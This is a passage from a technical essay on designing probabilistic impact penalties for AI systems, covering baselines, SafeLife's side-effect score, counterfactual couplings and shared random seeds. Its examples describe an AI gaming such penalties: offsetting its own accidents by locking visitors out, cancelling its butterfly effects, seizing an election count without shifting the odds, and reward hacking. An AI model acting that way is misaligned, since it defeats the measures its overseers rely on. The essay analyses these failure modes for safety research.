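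Designers want the AI to start, so they would make blocked signals rare. If the gas blocks one signal in a thousand, it takes about a million activations to collect 1,000 days without the AI. That is enough to estimate a 10% breakage rate to within about two percentage points. But a powerful AI might be switched on only once, under conditions nobody can repeat. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore have the AI estimate *R* from its own model of the world. The switch gives the two probabilities a clear meaning, but the accuracy of the estimates depends on the model.

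People can also spoil the baseline. The blog post *humans get different counterfactuals* points out that after such an unlikely failure, they might decide that all their models are wrong and behave strangely, or simply turn the AI on again. Suppose staff restart the AI on 90% of the days when the signal fails, and it then follows the higher-risk policy. The breakage rate given *not X* becomes

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.28

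and the penalty for the higher-risk policy falls from 0.20 to 0.02. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box so that people outside can't see whether it is running.

Another weakness of the formula is that *R* can shrink as the number of variables grows, even when the expected damage increases. *V* is meant to contain millions or even billions of variables, so that a powerful AI can't avoid disturbing some of them. But adding variables lowers the probability of any exact combination. Suppose there are thirty rooms, each with one vase that breaks independently. The higher-risk policy raises the expected number of broken vases from 3 to 9. The combination whose probability changes most is "all thirty intact", which falls from 0.9³⁰, about 4.2%, to almost nothing. *R* is therefore only 0.042, compared with 0.20 for a single room. With a hundred rooms, it is less than 0.0001.

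Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum as one option and say softer versions could work. One softer version, *total variation distance*, avoids this problem. It adds up the differences for all the combinations and halves the total. The result equals the largest change in the probability of any event, including broad ones such as "more than five vases broke". It is 0.20 for one room and 0.85 for thirty rooms.

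### When the AI can predict too well

The election example depends on nobody knowing how breakfast will affect the vote. If the AI can't predict this, it will give Alice about a 50% chance whether it is on or off, so making breakfast has no penalty. But an AI that serves apricots because it knows they will produce a vote for Alice does change the odds. Armstrong and Levinstein see this as an advantage, because the AI's ignorance helps separate its accidental effects from its deliberate ones.

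But suppose the AI can also predict that without it, the voter would have eaten biscuits and elected Bob. The probability of Alice winning is then 0 without the AI and 1 if it serves apricots. The AI now has a reason to serve biscuits, or to influence the voter in some other way, so that Bob still wins. A comment on the blog post *the mathematics of reduced impact help needed* makes the same objection, arguing that an AI with a coarse-grained impact measure would deploy enormous amounts of nanotechnology to cancel its own butterfly effects.

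The objection is weak if the AI can't foresee those effects, since they don't alter its probabilities and it has nothing to cancel. The objection becomes stronger as the AI's predictions improve. Limiting those predictions would be a poor remedy because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, an AI has to predict the consequences of its actions to avoid side effects. The designer could instead calculate the penalty from a coarser forecast that averages over details the AI may know.

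### How SafeLife scores side effects

SafeLife, the game in which Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation, scores side effects by comparing distributions. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) needed a score that would work in levels with random spawners. They warned in *SafeLife 1.0* that penalties based on reachability would work poorly there, because an AI almost never sees the same state twice.

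To calculate the score, they continue the game for 1,000 steps after the AI has finished and record every state. They then start again from the original state, let the same amount of time pass without the AI, and record another 1,000 states. For each set, they work out how often each square of the board contained a given type of cell. A square that contained a green cell in 600 of the 1,000 states has a green density of 0.6.

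The score is the *earth-mover distance* between the two maps of densities, which is the least work needed to turn one map into the other if the densities are treated as piles of earth. Moving one unit of density by *d* squares takes tanh(*d*/5) units of work, which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and approaches 1 for long distances. Creating or removing a unit of density takes 1 unit of work. An AI that nudges a pattern sideways therefore has a lower score than one that destroys it.

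In a level without randomness, an idle AI scores exactly zero. With spawners, two idle runs produce slightly different densities, and the distance between them is about 10% of the average number of randomly changing cells. Wainwright and Eckersley report that this distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of sampled states. Reducing it to about 1% would take 100,000 states.

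The idle AI's penalty of 0.18 in the vase room doesn't shrink with more pairs of runs, because the designer compares the outcomes within each pair before averaging. If the designer instead compares the breakage rates in two groups of 1,000 idle runs, the average difference is about 0.011, and it shrinks as the groups grow.

SafeLife takes all 1,000 states from a single run, which works only if the game is approximately *ergodic*. In an ergodic system, the share of time one long run spends in each condition matches the share of many separate runs found in that condition. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that this assumption is reasonable because SafeLife's patterns usually settle into fixed or repeating forms, or else grow and regrow within far fewer than 1,000 steps. In the test levels with spawners, fences also keep the random growth away from the fragile green patterns.

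The vase room isn't ergodic, because a broken vase stays broken. In a thousand successive states from one run, the vase would be either intact every time or broken every time. The designer would again be comparing single outcomes, and the idle AI's average penalty would still be 0.18. Many real side effects are also permanent, so estimating their odds requires many separate runs.

The score also considers each square separately. Suppose a visitor always breaks exactly one of two vases, each with 50% probability. An AI could change this so that both vases break on half of all days and neither breaks on the other half. Each vase would still break 50% of the time, so a score based on separate densities would be zero.

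### Later penalties on distributions

In 2021, Lindner and colleagues recommended penalizing an AI for how far the distribution of states under its actions diverges from the distribution under the baseline actions. Each distribution would average over every disturbance that doesn't come from the AI. Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that did this. Wainwright and Eckersley had used the idea in SafeLife, but only for testing, and said that training an AI on the same score would defeat the purpose of the test.

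*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) presents a training method of this kind for a different purpose, preventing reward hacking, where an AI earns a high score in a way its designer didn't intend. The penalty compares *occupancy measures*, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. The baseline is a trusted policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, rather than inaction. A neural network learns to tell the two policies' visits apart, and its output is used to estimate how far their occupancy measures diverge. The method works in random environments because it never pairs a particular run with a counterfactual one.

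Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the training of language models from human feedback. In all four, AIs trained with it did better on the true goal than AIs trained with the usual penalty, which compares only action probabilities.

However, a large change in the distribution isn't necessarily harmful. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploits a flaw in the reward, and one trained on the true reward. The researchers repeated the training with ten random seeds and looked for a penalty weight that would rank the third policy above the other two. Often no such weight existed, because any weight high enough to rule out the exploit also ruled out the improvement. Despite this work on distributions,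 *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* still describes the typical baseline in the side-effects literature as a state or trajectory.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, defines side effects using probabilities. An action has side effects if it changes the probabilities of the possible next external states, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't easily reverse the change by itself. The external state includes financial records, databases and messages to other people, among other things. For example, sending an email has side effects, but saving a draft doesn't.

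### An AI that breaks as many vases as it saves

All these methods compare how often things happen, so they can miss changes that cancel out, as in the swapped model. There the AI stops the visitor on the 10% of days when the vase would have broken, but knocks it over itself on one ninth of the remaining days. Its own breakage rate is

0.90 × 1/9 = 0.10

If the designer records only the vase's condition, the penalty for this compensating AI is therefore zero, although it changes the outcome on 20% of days.

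Someone who cares only about the number of broken vases may accept this score, but it is harder to accept in the election. If Alice and Bob each had a 50% chance of winning, an AI could seize control of the count and choose the winner by tossing a fair coin without changing those odds. A penalty on changes in the odds would be zero, even though the AI had taken the decision away from the voters.

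Such a penalty can also encourage an AI to offset its own side effects. Suppose the AI's task leads it to break the vase on 10% of days, and the visitor breaks it on a different 10%. The breakage rate is 20%, compared with 10% under inaction, so the penalty is 0.10. If the AI locks the visitor out, the rate falls to 10% and the penalty disappears. The AI therefore has a reason to lock visitors out to offset its own accidents. Without a task, it wouldn't have this reason, because locking the door would move the rate away from the baseline.

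Total variation distance is the smallest share of runs in which the outcome could have changed, given the two distributions. A distance of zero therefore shows only that the AI may have changed nothing. The compensating AI gets a false zero because its outcomes have the same distribution as those of an AI that never touched the vase.

### What recording more variables can reveal

A camera that records whether the visitor stumbles can reveal the compensating AI. Suppose the AI has no influence on whether the visitor stumbles, and every stumble breaks the vase unless the AI catches it.

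| What happens | Share of days with the AI idle | Share of days with the compensating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor stumbles, vase breaks | 0.10 | 0 |
| Visitor stumbles, vase survives | 0 | 0.10 |
| No stumble, vase breaks | 0 | 0.10 |
| No stumble, vase survives | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Armstrong and Levinstein's maximum is now 0.10, and total variation distance is 0.20, which equals the share of days on which the AI changed the outcome. To get these values, the designer has to look at stumbles and breakages together, because each on its own still happens on 10% of days.

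This works because a stumble determines what would have happened without the AI, and the AI can't alter the record of it. If the AI instead kept clumsy visitors out of the room, the camera would record no stumbles. A vase would break without a stumble with 10% probability, and nothing would happen with 90% probability, so the total variation distance would be only 0.10, half the true figure.

Incomplete records can leave the penalty at zero even when the AI changes what happens. In the earlier example, where the camera shows only whether a visitor is clumsy, the AI could prevent every break that a clumsy visitor would have caused and break the vase itself on the clumsy days when the visitor would not have. The vase would still break on half of the clumsy days, as it would if the AI did nothing, so the two distributions would be identical even though the AI had changed the outcome on every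 clumsy day.

An AI that can predict a stumble before it shows on camera could cause this deliberately. It could also happen without foresight, if standing in front of the shelf lets the AI shield the vase from visitors who lurch towards it but risks the AI knocking the vase with its elbow when they don't.

Sometimes no camera could record the missing fact, as when the AI opens the door early and the quantum draw at noon never happens.

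Recording every variable would bring back the original problem. With enough detail about the air in the room, any movement by the AI would produce a distribution that barely overlaps with the one under inaction, so the total variation distance between them would be close to its maximum of 1. The designer needs to record enough variables to expose compensation, but not so many that the penalty counts every butterfly effect.

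Park's analysis suggests a way to choose. Two events can be probabilistically independent because changing the first makes no difference to the second, as with a sneeze in London a moment before a tornado strikes Texas. They can also be independent because the second is so sensitive to the first that the changes leave no pattern, as with the butterfly. The odds of a distant tornado are the same whether or not the butterfly flaps its wings, even if we hold the rest of the weather exactly as it was.

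The compensating AI fails this test because the odds are no longer equal once we hold the visitor's behaviour fixed. On a day when the visitor stumbles, the vase is certain to break without the AI and certain to survive with it. A designer can therefore look for conditions that exist before the AI acts and help predict the outcome, then compare the odds separately under each condition. Averaging over all outside disturbances, as Lindner and colleagues propose, would hide these differences, so the designer should average only over disturbances that nobody can measure in time.

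## What is assumed when one coupling is chosen?

To catch an AI that breaks as many vases as it saves, a designer has to compare each actual outcome with a baseline outcome for the same occasion. Experiments don't determine which outcomes to pair, so the designer has to choose a coupling.

### A vase that can also chip

With two outcomes, most of the couplings that researchers recommend give the same answers. They come apart when a vase can also chip. Suppose the outcomes have these probabilities:

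| | Intact | Chipped | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's action | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Inaction | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The AI acts and the vase chips. How likely is it that the vase would also have chipped under inaction?

Independent draws give 30%, the ordinary probability of a chip under inaction. If *p* stands for the probabilities under the AI's action and *q* for those under inaction, this coupling is a product:

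P(actual = *x* and baseline = *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *q*(*y*)

Independent coupling assumes that nothing, such as a wobbly shelf or a clumsy visitor, affects both outcomes, so what happened is no evidence about what would have happened. It also produces the false penalty for an idle AI, which grows when outcomes are recorded in more detail. Two independent draws from the inaction row differ with probability 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, or 0.48 if the designer counts chips and breaks as one outcome.

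The *monotone coupling* uses one random number *U*, uniform between 0 and 1, for both worlds. The designer puts the outcomes in an order and gives each a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability. The outcome is the one whose stretch contains *U*. In symbols,

actual = *F*⁻¹(*U*), baseline = *G*⁻¹(*U*)

where *F* and *G* are the cumulative distribution functions, which add up the probabilities along the order. With the order intact, chipped, broken, the vase chips under the AI's action when *U* is between 0.5 and 0.7. Under inaction, it stays intact below 0.6 and chips between 0.6 and 0.9. Half of the chipped vases would therefore have chipped anyway, and the other half would have stayed intact.

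This coupling assumes that luck can be measured on a single scale and that worse luck never gives a better outcome under either action. That is plausible if *U* represents how hard a visitor bumps the shelf. But the answer depends on how the outcomes are ordered. If chipped comes first, the vase chips when *U* is below 0.2 under the AI's action and below 0.3 under inaction, so every vase that chips under the AI's action would also have chipped under inaction. Levels of damage have a natural order, but many outcomes don't, such as which of three ornaments a visitor knocks over.

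Oberst and Sontag (2019) give an example with four unordered states in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Under one action, states 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. Under another, they have probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Suppose someone takes the first action and state 2 follows, so *U* was between 0.25 and 0.5. The other action would certainly have led to state 3 if the stretches run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and to state 4 if they run in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. No experiment can provide evidence for one order over the other.

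Oberst and Sontag also find state 3 an implausible answer. Switching actions doesn't change the probability of state 2 and makes state 3 less likely, yet the outcome changes from state 2 to state 3.

### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max mechanism

To exclude answers like that, Oberst and Sontag proposed a condition called *counterfactual stability*. If outcome *i* happened, a different outcome *j* could have happened under the other action only if

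*q*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ > *q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ

So the outcome can change from *i* to *j* only if the switch multiplies the probability of *j* by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of *i*. In the four-state example, the factor is 1 for state 2, 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. Stability therefore rules out a change from 2 to 3 but permits a change from 2 to 4.

With two outcomes, the condition amounts to *monotonicity*, an assumption that epidemiologists already used. Under this assumption, a policy that raises the breakage rate never saves a vase that would otherwise have broken. This determines the whole coupling. When a vase breaks under the higher-risk policy, the chance that it would have broken anyway is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. For the equal-risk policy, the condition requires the matched model, so it excludes by assumption an AI that shields the vase on some days and knocks it over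 on others.

With three or more outcomes, stability restricts the answer without supplying one, so Oberst and Sontag added a specific mechanism. It gives each outcome *j* its own noise *g*ⱼ, computed as −log(−log *u*) from a separate uniform number *u*. Noise of this kind has a *Gumbel distribution*. The outcome is the one with the highest score:

outcome = the *j* with the largest log *p*ⱼ + *g*ⱼ

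Statisticians call this the *Gumbel-max trick*, and it reproduces the probabilities *p* exactly. To get a counterfactual, we infer which noise values could have made the actual outcome win, keep them, replace log *p* with log *q*, and find the new winner. With the noise fixed, another outcome can overtake the old winner only if its probability is multiplied by a larger factor than the winner's, so the mechanism is stable. In the vase example, switching to inaction multiplies the probability of a chip by 1.5, of an intact vase by 1.2 and of a break by one third. The chip has the largest factor, so a vase that chipped would certainly have chipped under inaction too.

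Oberst and Sontag also had practical reasons for this choice. The mechanism doesn't require the outcomes to be ordered, it works with any trained model that has discrete states, and its noise is easy to sample. They also knew of no other stable mechanism that could reproduce every discrete distribution. Tsirtsis and colleagues also assume Gumbel-max causal models, but their stability condition covers comparisons between different starting states as well. It assumes that the luck of one situation carries over to another, even after the actual and counterfactual paths have separated.

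Stability contradicts the monotone coupling that orders the outcomes as intact, chipped, broken. In that coupling, half the chipped vases would have been intact under inaction. Stability rules this out because inaction raises the probability of a chip by a larger factor than the probability of an intact vase. But the coupling has a sensible explanation: if visitors bump the shelf harder when the AI is in their way, a bump that chipped the vase might otherwise have done nothing. Someone who believes that explanation has to reject stability, even though stability sounds like common sense.

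### The sepsis experiment

Oberst and Sontag tried their mechanism on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each simulated patient has four vital signs, and a doctor can use three treatments. Patients go home when all their vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped, and they die if three or more signs are abnormal at once. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose levels fluctuate.

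The researchers simulated treating 1,000 patients for up to 20 steps each, using a policy based on the simulator's rules that took a random alternative action 5% of the time. They then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, learned a Markov decision process from the remaining data, and trained a new treatment policy on it. Two standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the old one, but it did worse than the old one in the simulator.

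They next used the Gumbel-max mechanism to generate five counterfactual courses for each patient. On average these were just as overoptimistic, but they helped identify individual patients worth examining. In 10% of the records, the patient had died and the model implied that the new policy would probably have saved them. For one such patient, the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The model had no glucose data, and it had learned that patients go home when their other signs are normal and treatment stops.

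This is a good use of counterfactuals, because a doctor who reads the patient's chart can spot the mistake. But it doesn't test the coupling, because the error was in the model's transition probabilities, and Oberst and Sontag didn't compare their counterfactuals with what the simulator would have produced with the same random draws. They left the effect of choosing a different causal model to later work. An impact penalty also lacks this human check, because the number goes straight into the AI's reward.

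### Stability allows more than one answer

Oberst and Sontag left open whether any mechanism other than Gumbel-max could satisfy their stability condition. According to *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), later researchers found that others do. Stable couplings can give very different answers in the four-state example. After state 2 occurs, the other action would certainly have led to state 2 as well under one stable coupling, and would certainly have led to state 4 under another. The Gumbel-max mechanism gives 77% for state 2 and 23% for state 4.

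The same paper recovers a unique answer by adding an assumption from the theory of choice, associated with the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The assumption is that each option has a fixed score plus its own independent random disturbance, and the option with the highest total is chosen. If the probabilities also follow the softmax formula that language models use, the disturbances must be Gumbel noise. This may suit a program that picks among words, but whether a vase chips or breaks isn't settled by comparing independently disturbed scores, since a single bump can determine both.

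Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, worked out how often the Gumbel-max mechanism leaves the outcome unchanged:

P(actual and baseline are both *i*) = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ max(*p*ⱼ/*p*ᵢ, *q*ⱼ/*q*ᵢ))

The sum covers every outcome *j* other than *i*. In the vase example, the probability that both outcomes are the same is about 0.476 for intact, 0.200 for chipped and 0.100 for broken, so the outcome differs with probability 0.224. The smallest probability any coupling could give is 0.20, so the Gumbel-max mechanism changes the outcome more often than the two distributions require. However, Lorberbom and colleagues prove that its probability of no change is always at least half the highest possible.

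### Optimal transport and least change

*Optimal transport* chooses a coupling by cost. The designer assigns a cost *c*(*x*, *y*) to every pair of actual and baseline outcomes, and the coupling *π* is the one with the lowest average cost:

minimise Σ *π*(*x*, *y*) · *c*(*x*, *y*)

If every difference has a penalty of 1 and every match a penalty of 0, the result is a *least-change coupling*. It gives matching outcomes the highest total probability possible, which is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 in the vase example. Under this coupling, every vase that chipped would have chipped anyway.

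Now suppose the designer scores intact as 0, chipped as 1 and broken as 2, and uses the squared difference as the cost. The coupling with the lowest expected cost is then the monotone one, which matches outcomes in order of damage, and only half the chipped vases would have chipped anyway. If the cost is the absolute difference instead, the two couplings tie at 0.3. A transport coupling therefore assumes that the world pairs outcomes in the way that minimizes a cost function the designer chose.

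Another problem with least change is that no single noise mechanism gives a least-change coupling for every pair of distributions over three outcomes, as Lorberbom and colleagues prove. Suppose that inaction leaves the vase intact or chipped, policy A leaves it chipped or broken, and policy B leaves it intact or broken, with the two outcomes equally likely in each case. If the noise leaves the vase intact under inaction, least change between inaction and B requires the vase to be intact under B too. Least change between inaction and A requires the vase to be chipped under A only when it is chipped under inaction, so here it must break under A. But least change between A and B then requires it to break under B as well, which contradicts the first requirement.

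Over one step, a designer can avoid the contradiction by comparing each policy only with inaction, so that A and B are never compared with each other. Over many steps, the actual and baseline worlds end up in different states, and a mechanism that reuses its noise has to pair many distributions with one another.

The table compares the couplings when the penalty is 1 for any difference between the actual and baseline vase.

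| Coupling | If it chipped, chance that it would have chipped anyway | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 0.61 |
| Monotone: intact, chipped, broken | 50% | 0.30 |
| Monotone: chipped, intact, broken | 100% | 0.30 |
| Gumbel-max | 100% | 0.22 |
| Least-change | 100% | 0.20 |

These differences can change which policy the AI prefers. Suppose it could instead follow a careless policy that chips 55% of vases, breaks 10% and leaves 35% intact. Under the monotone coupling in order of damage, the careless policy has a penalty of 0.25, and the original action, which breaks three times as many vases, has a penalty of 0.30. Under the Gumbel-max mechanism, the penalties are 0.27 for the careless policy and 0.22 for the original action, so the AI has a reason to choose the original action.

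Lorberbom and colleagues recommend choosing a mechanism by a numerical goal, such as low variance when estimating the difference between two treatments. In one of their tests, where the value of an outcome rose steadily along the order, the monotone coupling had the lowest possible variance, 8.14, compared with 14.02 for Gumbel-max and 16.51 for independent draws. In another test, where the values rose and fell irregularly, the monotone coupling had the highest variance, 0.91, compared with 0.83 for independent draws, 0.50 for Gumbel-max, and 0.21 for a mechanism the researchers trained for the purpose.

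Choosing the coupling with the lowest variance is sound when estimating an average difference between treatments, because every coupling gives the same average and lower variance only reduces the number of samples needed. It isn't sound for a compare-first penalty, because the penalty's average depends on the coupling. A designer who picked the coupling with the least variation between the two worlds would make the AI's impact look small.

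### Invertible mechanisms

When damage comes in degrees, a designer can assume that the mechanism is *invertible*, meaning that each outcome could have come from only one noise value. The counterfactual then has no randomness left. The most common version is *additive noise*, where the outcome is the sum of a predictable part that depends on the action and a random part that doesn't.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* shows how much the counterfactual result depends on this form. In an invented drug trial, the health score at each dose *t* follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 sin(π*t*/14) and a standard deviation of 1. Alice receives a dose of 4 and scores 5, well below the mean of 7.8 for that dose. The mean at a dose of 6 is 9.7. If the noise is additive, Alice would have kept the same rank among patients at that dose and scored 6.9.

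Another model reverses the sign of the noise for doses above 5. It fits the same trial, because a bell curve looks the same when flipped, but it predicts that Alice would have scored 12.6. A third model gives each dose its own noise, correlated with the noise at nearby doses, and predicts a score of about 8.0, give or take 0.8. Changing the coefficients of the additive model never produces these alternatives, because it changes the drug's average effect but preserves everyone's rank.

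An analyst may therefore choose a coupling without noticing, by adopting additive noise for convenience. Part of this assumption can be tested, because additive noise implies the same spread of outcomes for every action. But Alice's trial passes that test, and so does the model that flips the noise.

Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume additive noise in *CAFE*, a system that predicts individual counterfactuals from ordinary records. They prove that additive noise, a known causal diagram and a known distribution of outcomes together determine what would have happened to each individual. Several diagrams may fit the same records but imply different counterfactuals for an individual, so CAFE averages the predictions, weighted by each diagram's plausibility. It had a lower average error than seven rival methods on six of seven simulated datasets. All seven datasets had additive noise, so the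 comparison measures how well the methods estimate when that assumption is true.

### The identification theorems of 2025

Two papers from 2025 prove that stronger versions of these assumptions determine every counterfactual. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, call two causal models *exogenously isomorphic* if relabelling the noise values of each variable, one for one, turns one model into the other. The relabelling must preserve the noise's probabilities, and each relabelled value must produce the same outcome as before for every setting of the variable's causes. Such models imply the same answer to every counterfactual question.

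The relabelling has to be the same for every action, whereas those in *Counterfactual World Models* can differ between actions. Chen and Du therefore need an assumption that rules out action-dependent relabellings. One of their theorems assumes that the map from outcomes under one action to outcomes under another is already known. This makes the counterfactual unique, but the map is what an investigator wants to find out, and Chen and Du acknowledge that it is hard to verify.

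Their more usable result concerns *triangular monotonic* models. If an outcome has several components, such as a vase's position east and north, the components come in a fixed order, and each depends on its own noise and possibly on the noise of earlier components. Each component must also either always rise or always fall as its own noise increases, in the same direction whatever the action. The theorem also assumes that the causal order is known, that the noises of different variables are independent, and that the data distribution is known and has positive density everywhere. All models that meet these conditions give the same counterfactuals. When the outcome has one component, everyone keeps their rank, as Alice did under additive noise.

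*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) assumes that the real process turns noise into outcomes by moving it as little as possible in total. This assumption is meant to avoid putting an outcome's components in an arbitrary order, which makes little sense for the pixels of an image. A neural network learns a flow that gradually moves the noise to the outcomes in this way. Running the flow backwards from an actual outcome recovers its noise, and running it forwards from that noise for another action gives the counterfactual.

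Their theorem requires the noise to have as many dimensions as the outcome, to be independent of the outcome's causes, and to be uniform over a cube. It also requires the outcomes to have smooth enough distributions over suitable regions. Using the optimal transport flow rules out the rotations of the noise that one-to-one equations alone would allow, so the flow for each action is unique. The choice of noise distribution still matters, as De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues point out, and nobody observes the noise.

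They also claim that the resulting map between actions preserves rank in a sense that extends to many dimensions. This can fail, because applying one rank-preserving map after another doesn't always preserve rank. For example, stretch a plane tenfold from north to south, then send each point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + 0.9*y*, 0.9*x* + *y*). Each step preserves rank in their sense, but together they change the difference between two points from (1, −0.2) to (−0.8, −1.1), so the point that was further east ends up further west. The counterfactual is still unique under their assumptions, but it may not preserve rank, which is what made the assumptions attractive.

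Different assumptions can also each give a unique answer, and these answers can differ. Suppose the AI's action moves a vase east and north by two independent amounts, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the AI does nothing, each amount has the same distribution, but the two have a correlation of 0.6. The AI acts, and the vase ends up at (1, 0), one unit east of where it started.

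| Rule for the noise | Where the vase would have been under inaction |
|---|---|
| Triangular, with east first | (1, 0.6) |
| Triangular, with north first | (0.8, 0) |
| Optimal transport from bell-curve noise | (0.95, 0.32) |

All three rules reproduce both distributions exactly, so no number of trials could distinguish them. Trials could not refute the triangular assumption either. A triangular map that preserves the order of each component exists between any two distributions with positive density, a standard result that Chen and Du use in their proof. One can therefore write a triangular model that fits whatever distributions the trials of two actions produce. The theorems are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the coupling comes from the assumption, not from the data.

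De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on simulated points that lie on ellipses, where they knew the true counterfactuals. Its average error was 0.76%, compared with 2.30% for a similar flow without optimal transport and 607% for an earlier method. They also generated counterfactual chest X-rays, such as one showing the same patient at a different age. They had no true counterfactuals to compare these with, so they checked properties such as whether reversing a change restores the original image. They warn that passing such checks isn't evidence that the counterfactuals are causally valid.

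### Reasons for a choice, tested on an impact penalty

Knowledge of the physical mechanism is the best reason for choosing a coupling. Suppose the force of a bump determines the damage, and the AI affects the vase only by narrowing the passage, which makes every bump somewhat harder. The monotone coupling in order of damage then follows from this mechanism, and a force sensor on the shelf could help check it. The mechanism no longer justifies this coupling if the AI can also step in front of the shelf or catch the vase with its elbow, because the hardest bumps may then do the least damage.

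The type of outcome is a weaker reason for choosing a coupling. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, recommend a monotone coupling for ordered outcomes and Gumbel-max for unordered ones. They tested this on simulated data with known counterfactuals. On two ordered variables, the counterfactual errors, measured by total variation distance, were 0.23 and 0.27 with Gumbel-max and 0.07 and 0.05 with the monotone coupling.

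With the wrong coupling, the model's ordinary predictions kept improving as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples, but its counterfactual error levelled off at 0.21 to 0.24. The opposite mistake was easier to notice, because the error in the ordinary predictions rose from 0.03 to 0.18 when Sinnott and colleagues imposed an order on unordered outcomes.

They argue that people usually know whether outcomes have an order even when they don't know the mechanism. That is true of vases, but an order of outcomes doesn't guarantee that luck which is good under one action is also good under another. In the swapped model, "intact" and "broken" are still ordered, but the AI's action reverses which visits are dangerous. The simulated data came from mechanisms in which good luck was the same under each action, so the tests support the monotone coupling over Gumbel-max but don't rule out a coupling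 like the swapped one.

A third possible reason is that the answer shouldn't depend on arbitrary labels. Gumbel-max treats all outcomes alike, so renaming or reordering them doesn't change its answer, but merging them can. Suppose the penalty counts only changes between an intact vase and a damaged one. If the record has a single category for damage, Gumbel-max gives the AI's original action an average penalty of 0.10. If the record separates chips from breaks, it gives 0.15. The monotone coupling in order of damage gives 0.10 either way, but reordering the outcomes can change its answer. Both mechanisms can therefore depend on arbitrary choices in how the designer describes the room.

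Least change is intuitive because we tend to imagine an alternative past that differs from the real one no more than it has to. In an impact penalty, it always attributes as little change to the AI as the probabilities allow. The average penalty is then the total variation distance, so the designer is again penalising changes in probabilities.

When the only recorded outcomes are "intact" and "broken", the monotone coupling, Gumbel-max and least change all reduce to the matched model. They give zero penalty to the AI that breaks as many vases as it saves.

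## Does rerunning a simulator with the same random seed give the baseline?

Reusing a simulator's random seed does not settle the choice of a coupling. The designer can run the vase room with the AI at work, run it again with the AI idle and the same seed, and compare the two vases. Krakovna and colleagues had this comparison in mind in 2020 when they made the penalty depend on the seed. But sharing a seed guarantees only that both runs get the same list of random numbers. The program's code determines which event uses which number and how that number affects the event.

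### Common random numbers

Reusing random numbers across simulations is an old technique called *common random numbers*. It dates back to the 1950s, according to Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Its usual purpose is to save computing time. If *Y*₁ is the outcome with some intervention and *Y*₀ is the outcome without it, the variance of the difference is

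Var(*Y*₁ − *Y*₀) = Var(*Y*₁) + Var(*Y*₀) − 2 Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when the two outcomes tend to rise and fall together. Sharing random numbers usually makes it positive, so the difference varies less and the researcher needs fewer runs to estimate its average.

The higher-risk policy breaks the vase 30% of the time, and inaction breaks it 10% of the time. With separate random numbers, the variance of the difference between the two runs is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30. If both runs use the same random number, and the vase breaks whenever that number is below the breakage rate, the variance falls to 0.16, so the researcher needs only about half as many pairs of runs for the same precision.

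The average difference is 0.20 in both cases, so a bad pairing only wastes computing time here, but it would change the value of a compare-first penalty.

### How one extra draw changes everything after it

Most simulation programs take their random numbers from a single stream, in order. Suppose a house has four vases, A to D, and each breaks if its number is below 0.10. When the AI works, it first uses one random number to choose which box to lift. The choice of box has no effect on the vases. Both runs start from the same seed, which gives these five numbers:

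| Number in the stream | Use when the AI is idle | Use when the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Vase A survives | AI chooses a box |
| 0.35 | Vase B survives | Vase A survives |
| 0.04 | Vase C breaks | Vase B breaks |
| 0.81 | Vase D survives | Vase C survives |
| 0.57 | Not used | Vase D survives |

The comparison seems to show that the AI broke vase B and saved vase C, although it only chose a box. If the penalty is 1 for each vase that differs, the AI's penalty is 2 when it should be 0. Over many seeds, the average penalty is 0.18 per vase, the same as for two unrelated seeds. An idle AI gets zero because its two runs are identical, so an AI trained on this penalty would learn to avoid actions that use up a random number, whatever they do to the vases.

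*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains how a placebo vaccine causes the same problem in disease models. The program draws one extra random number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked. The placebo never works, but the extra draws shift every later number, so different people catch the disease. The code in effect creates a causal link between people who never meet, because whether one person falls ill determines which number the program uses for the next.

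Ordinary checks on the simulator won't reveal that the pairing between the vaccinated and unvaccinated populations is wrong. As Buffalo and colleagues point out, the program still gives the right probabilities for each population.

### Giving each event its own number

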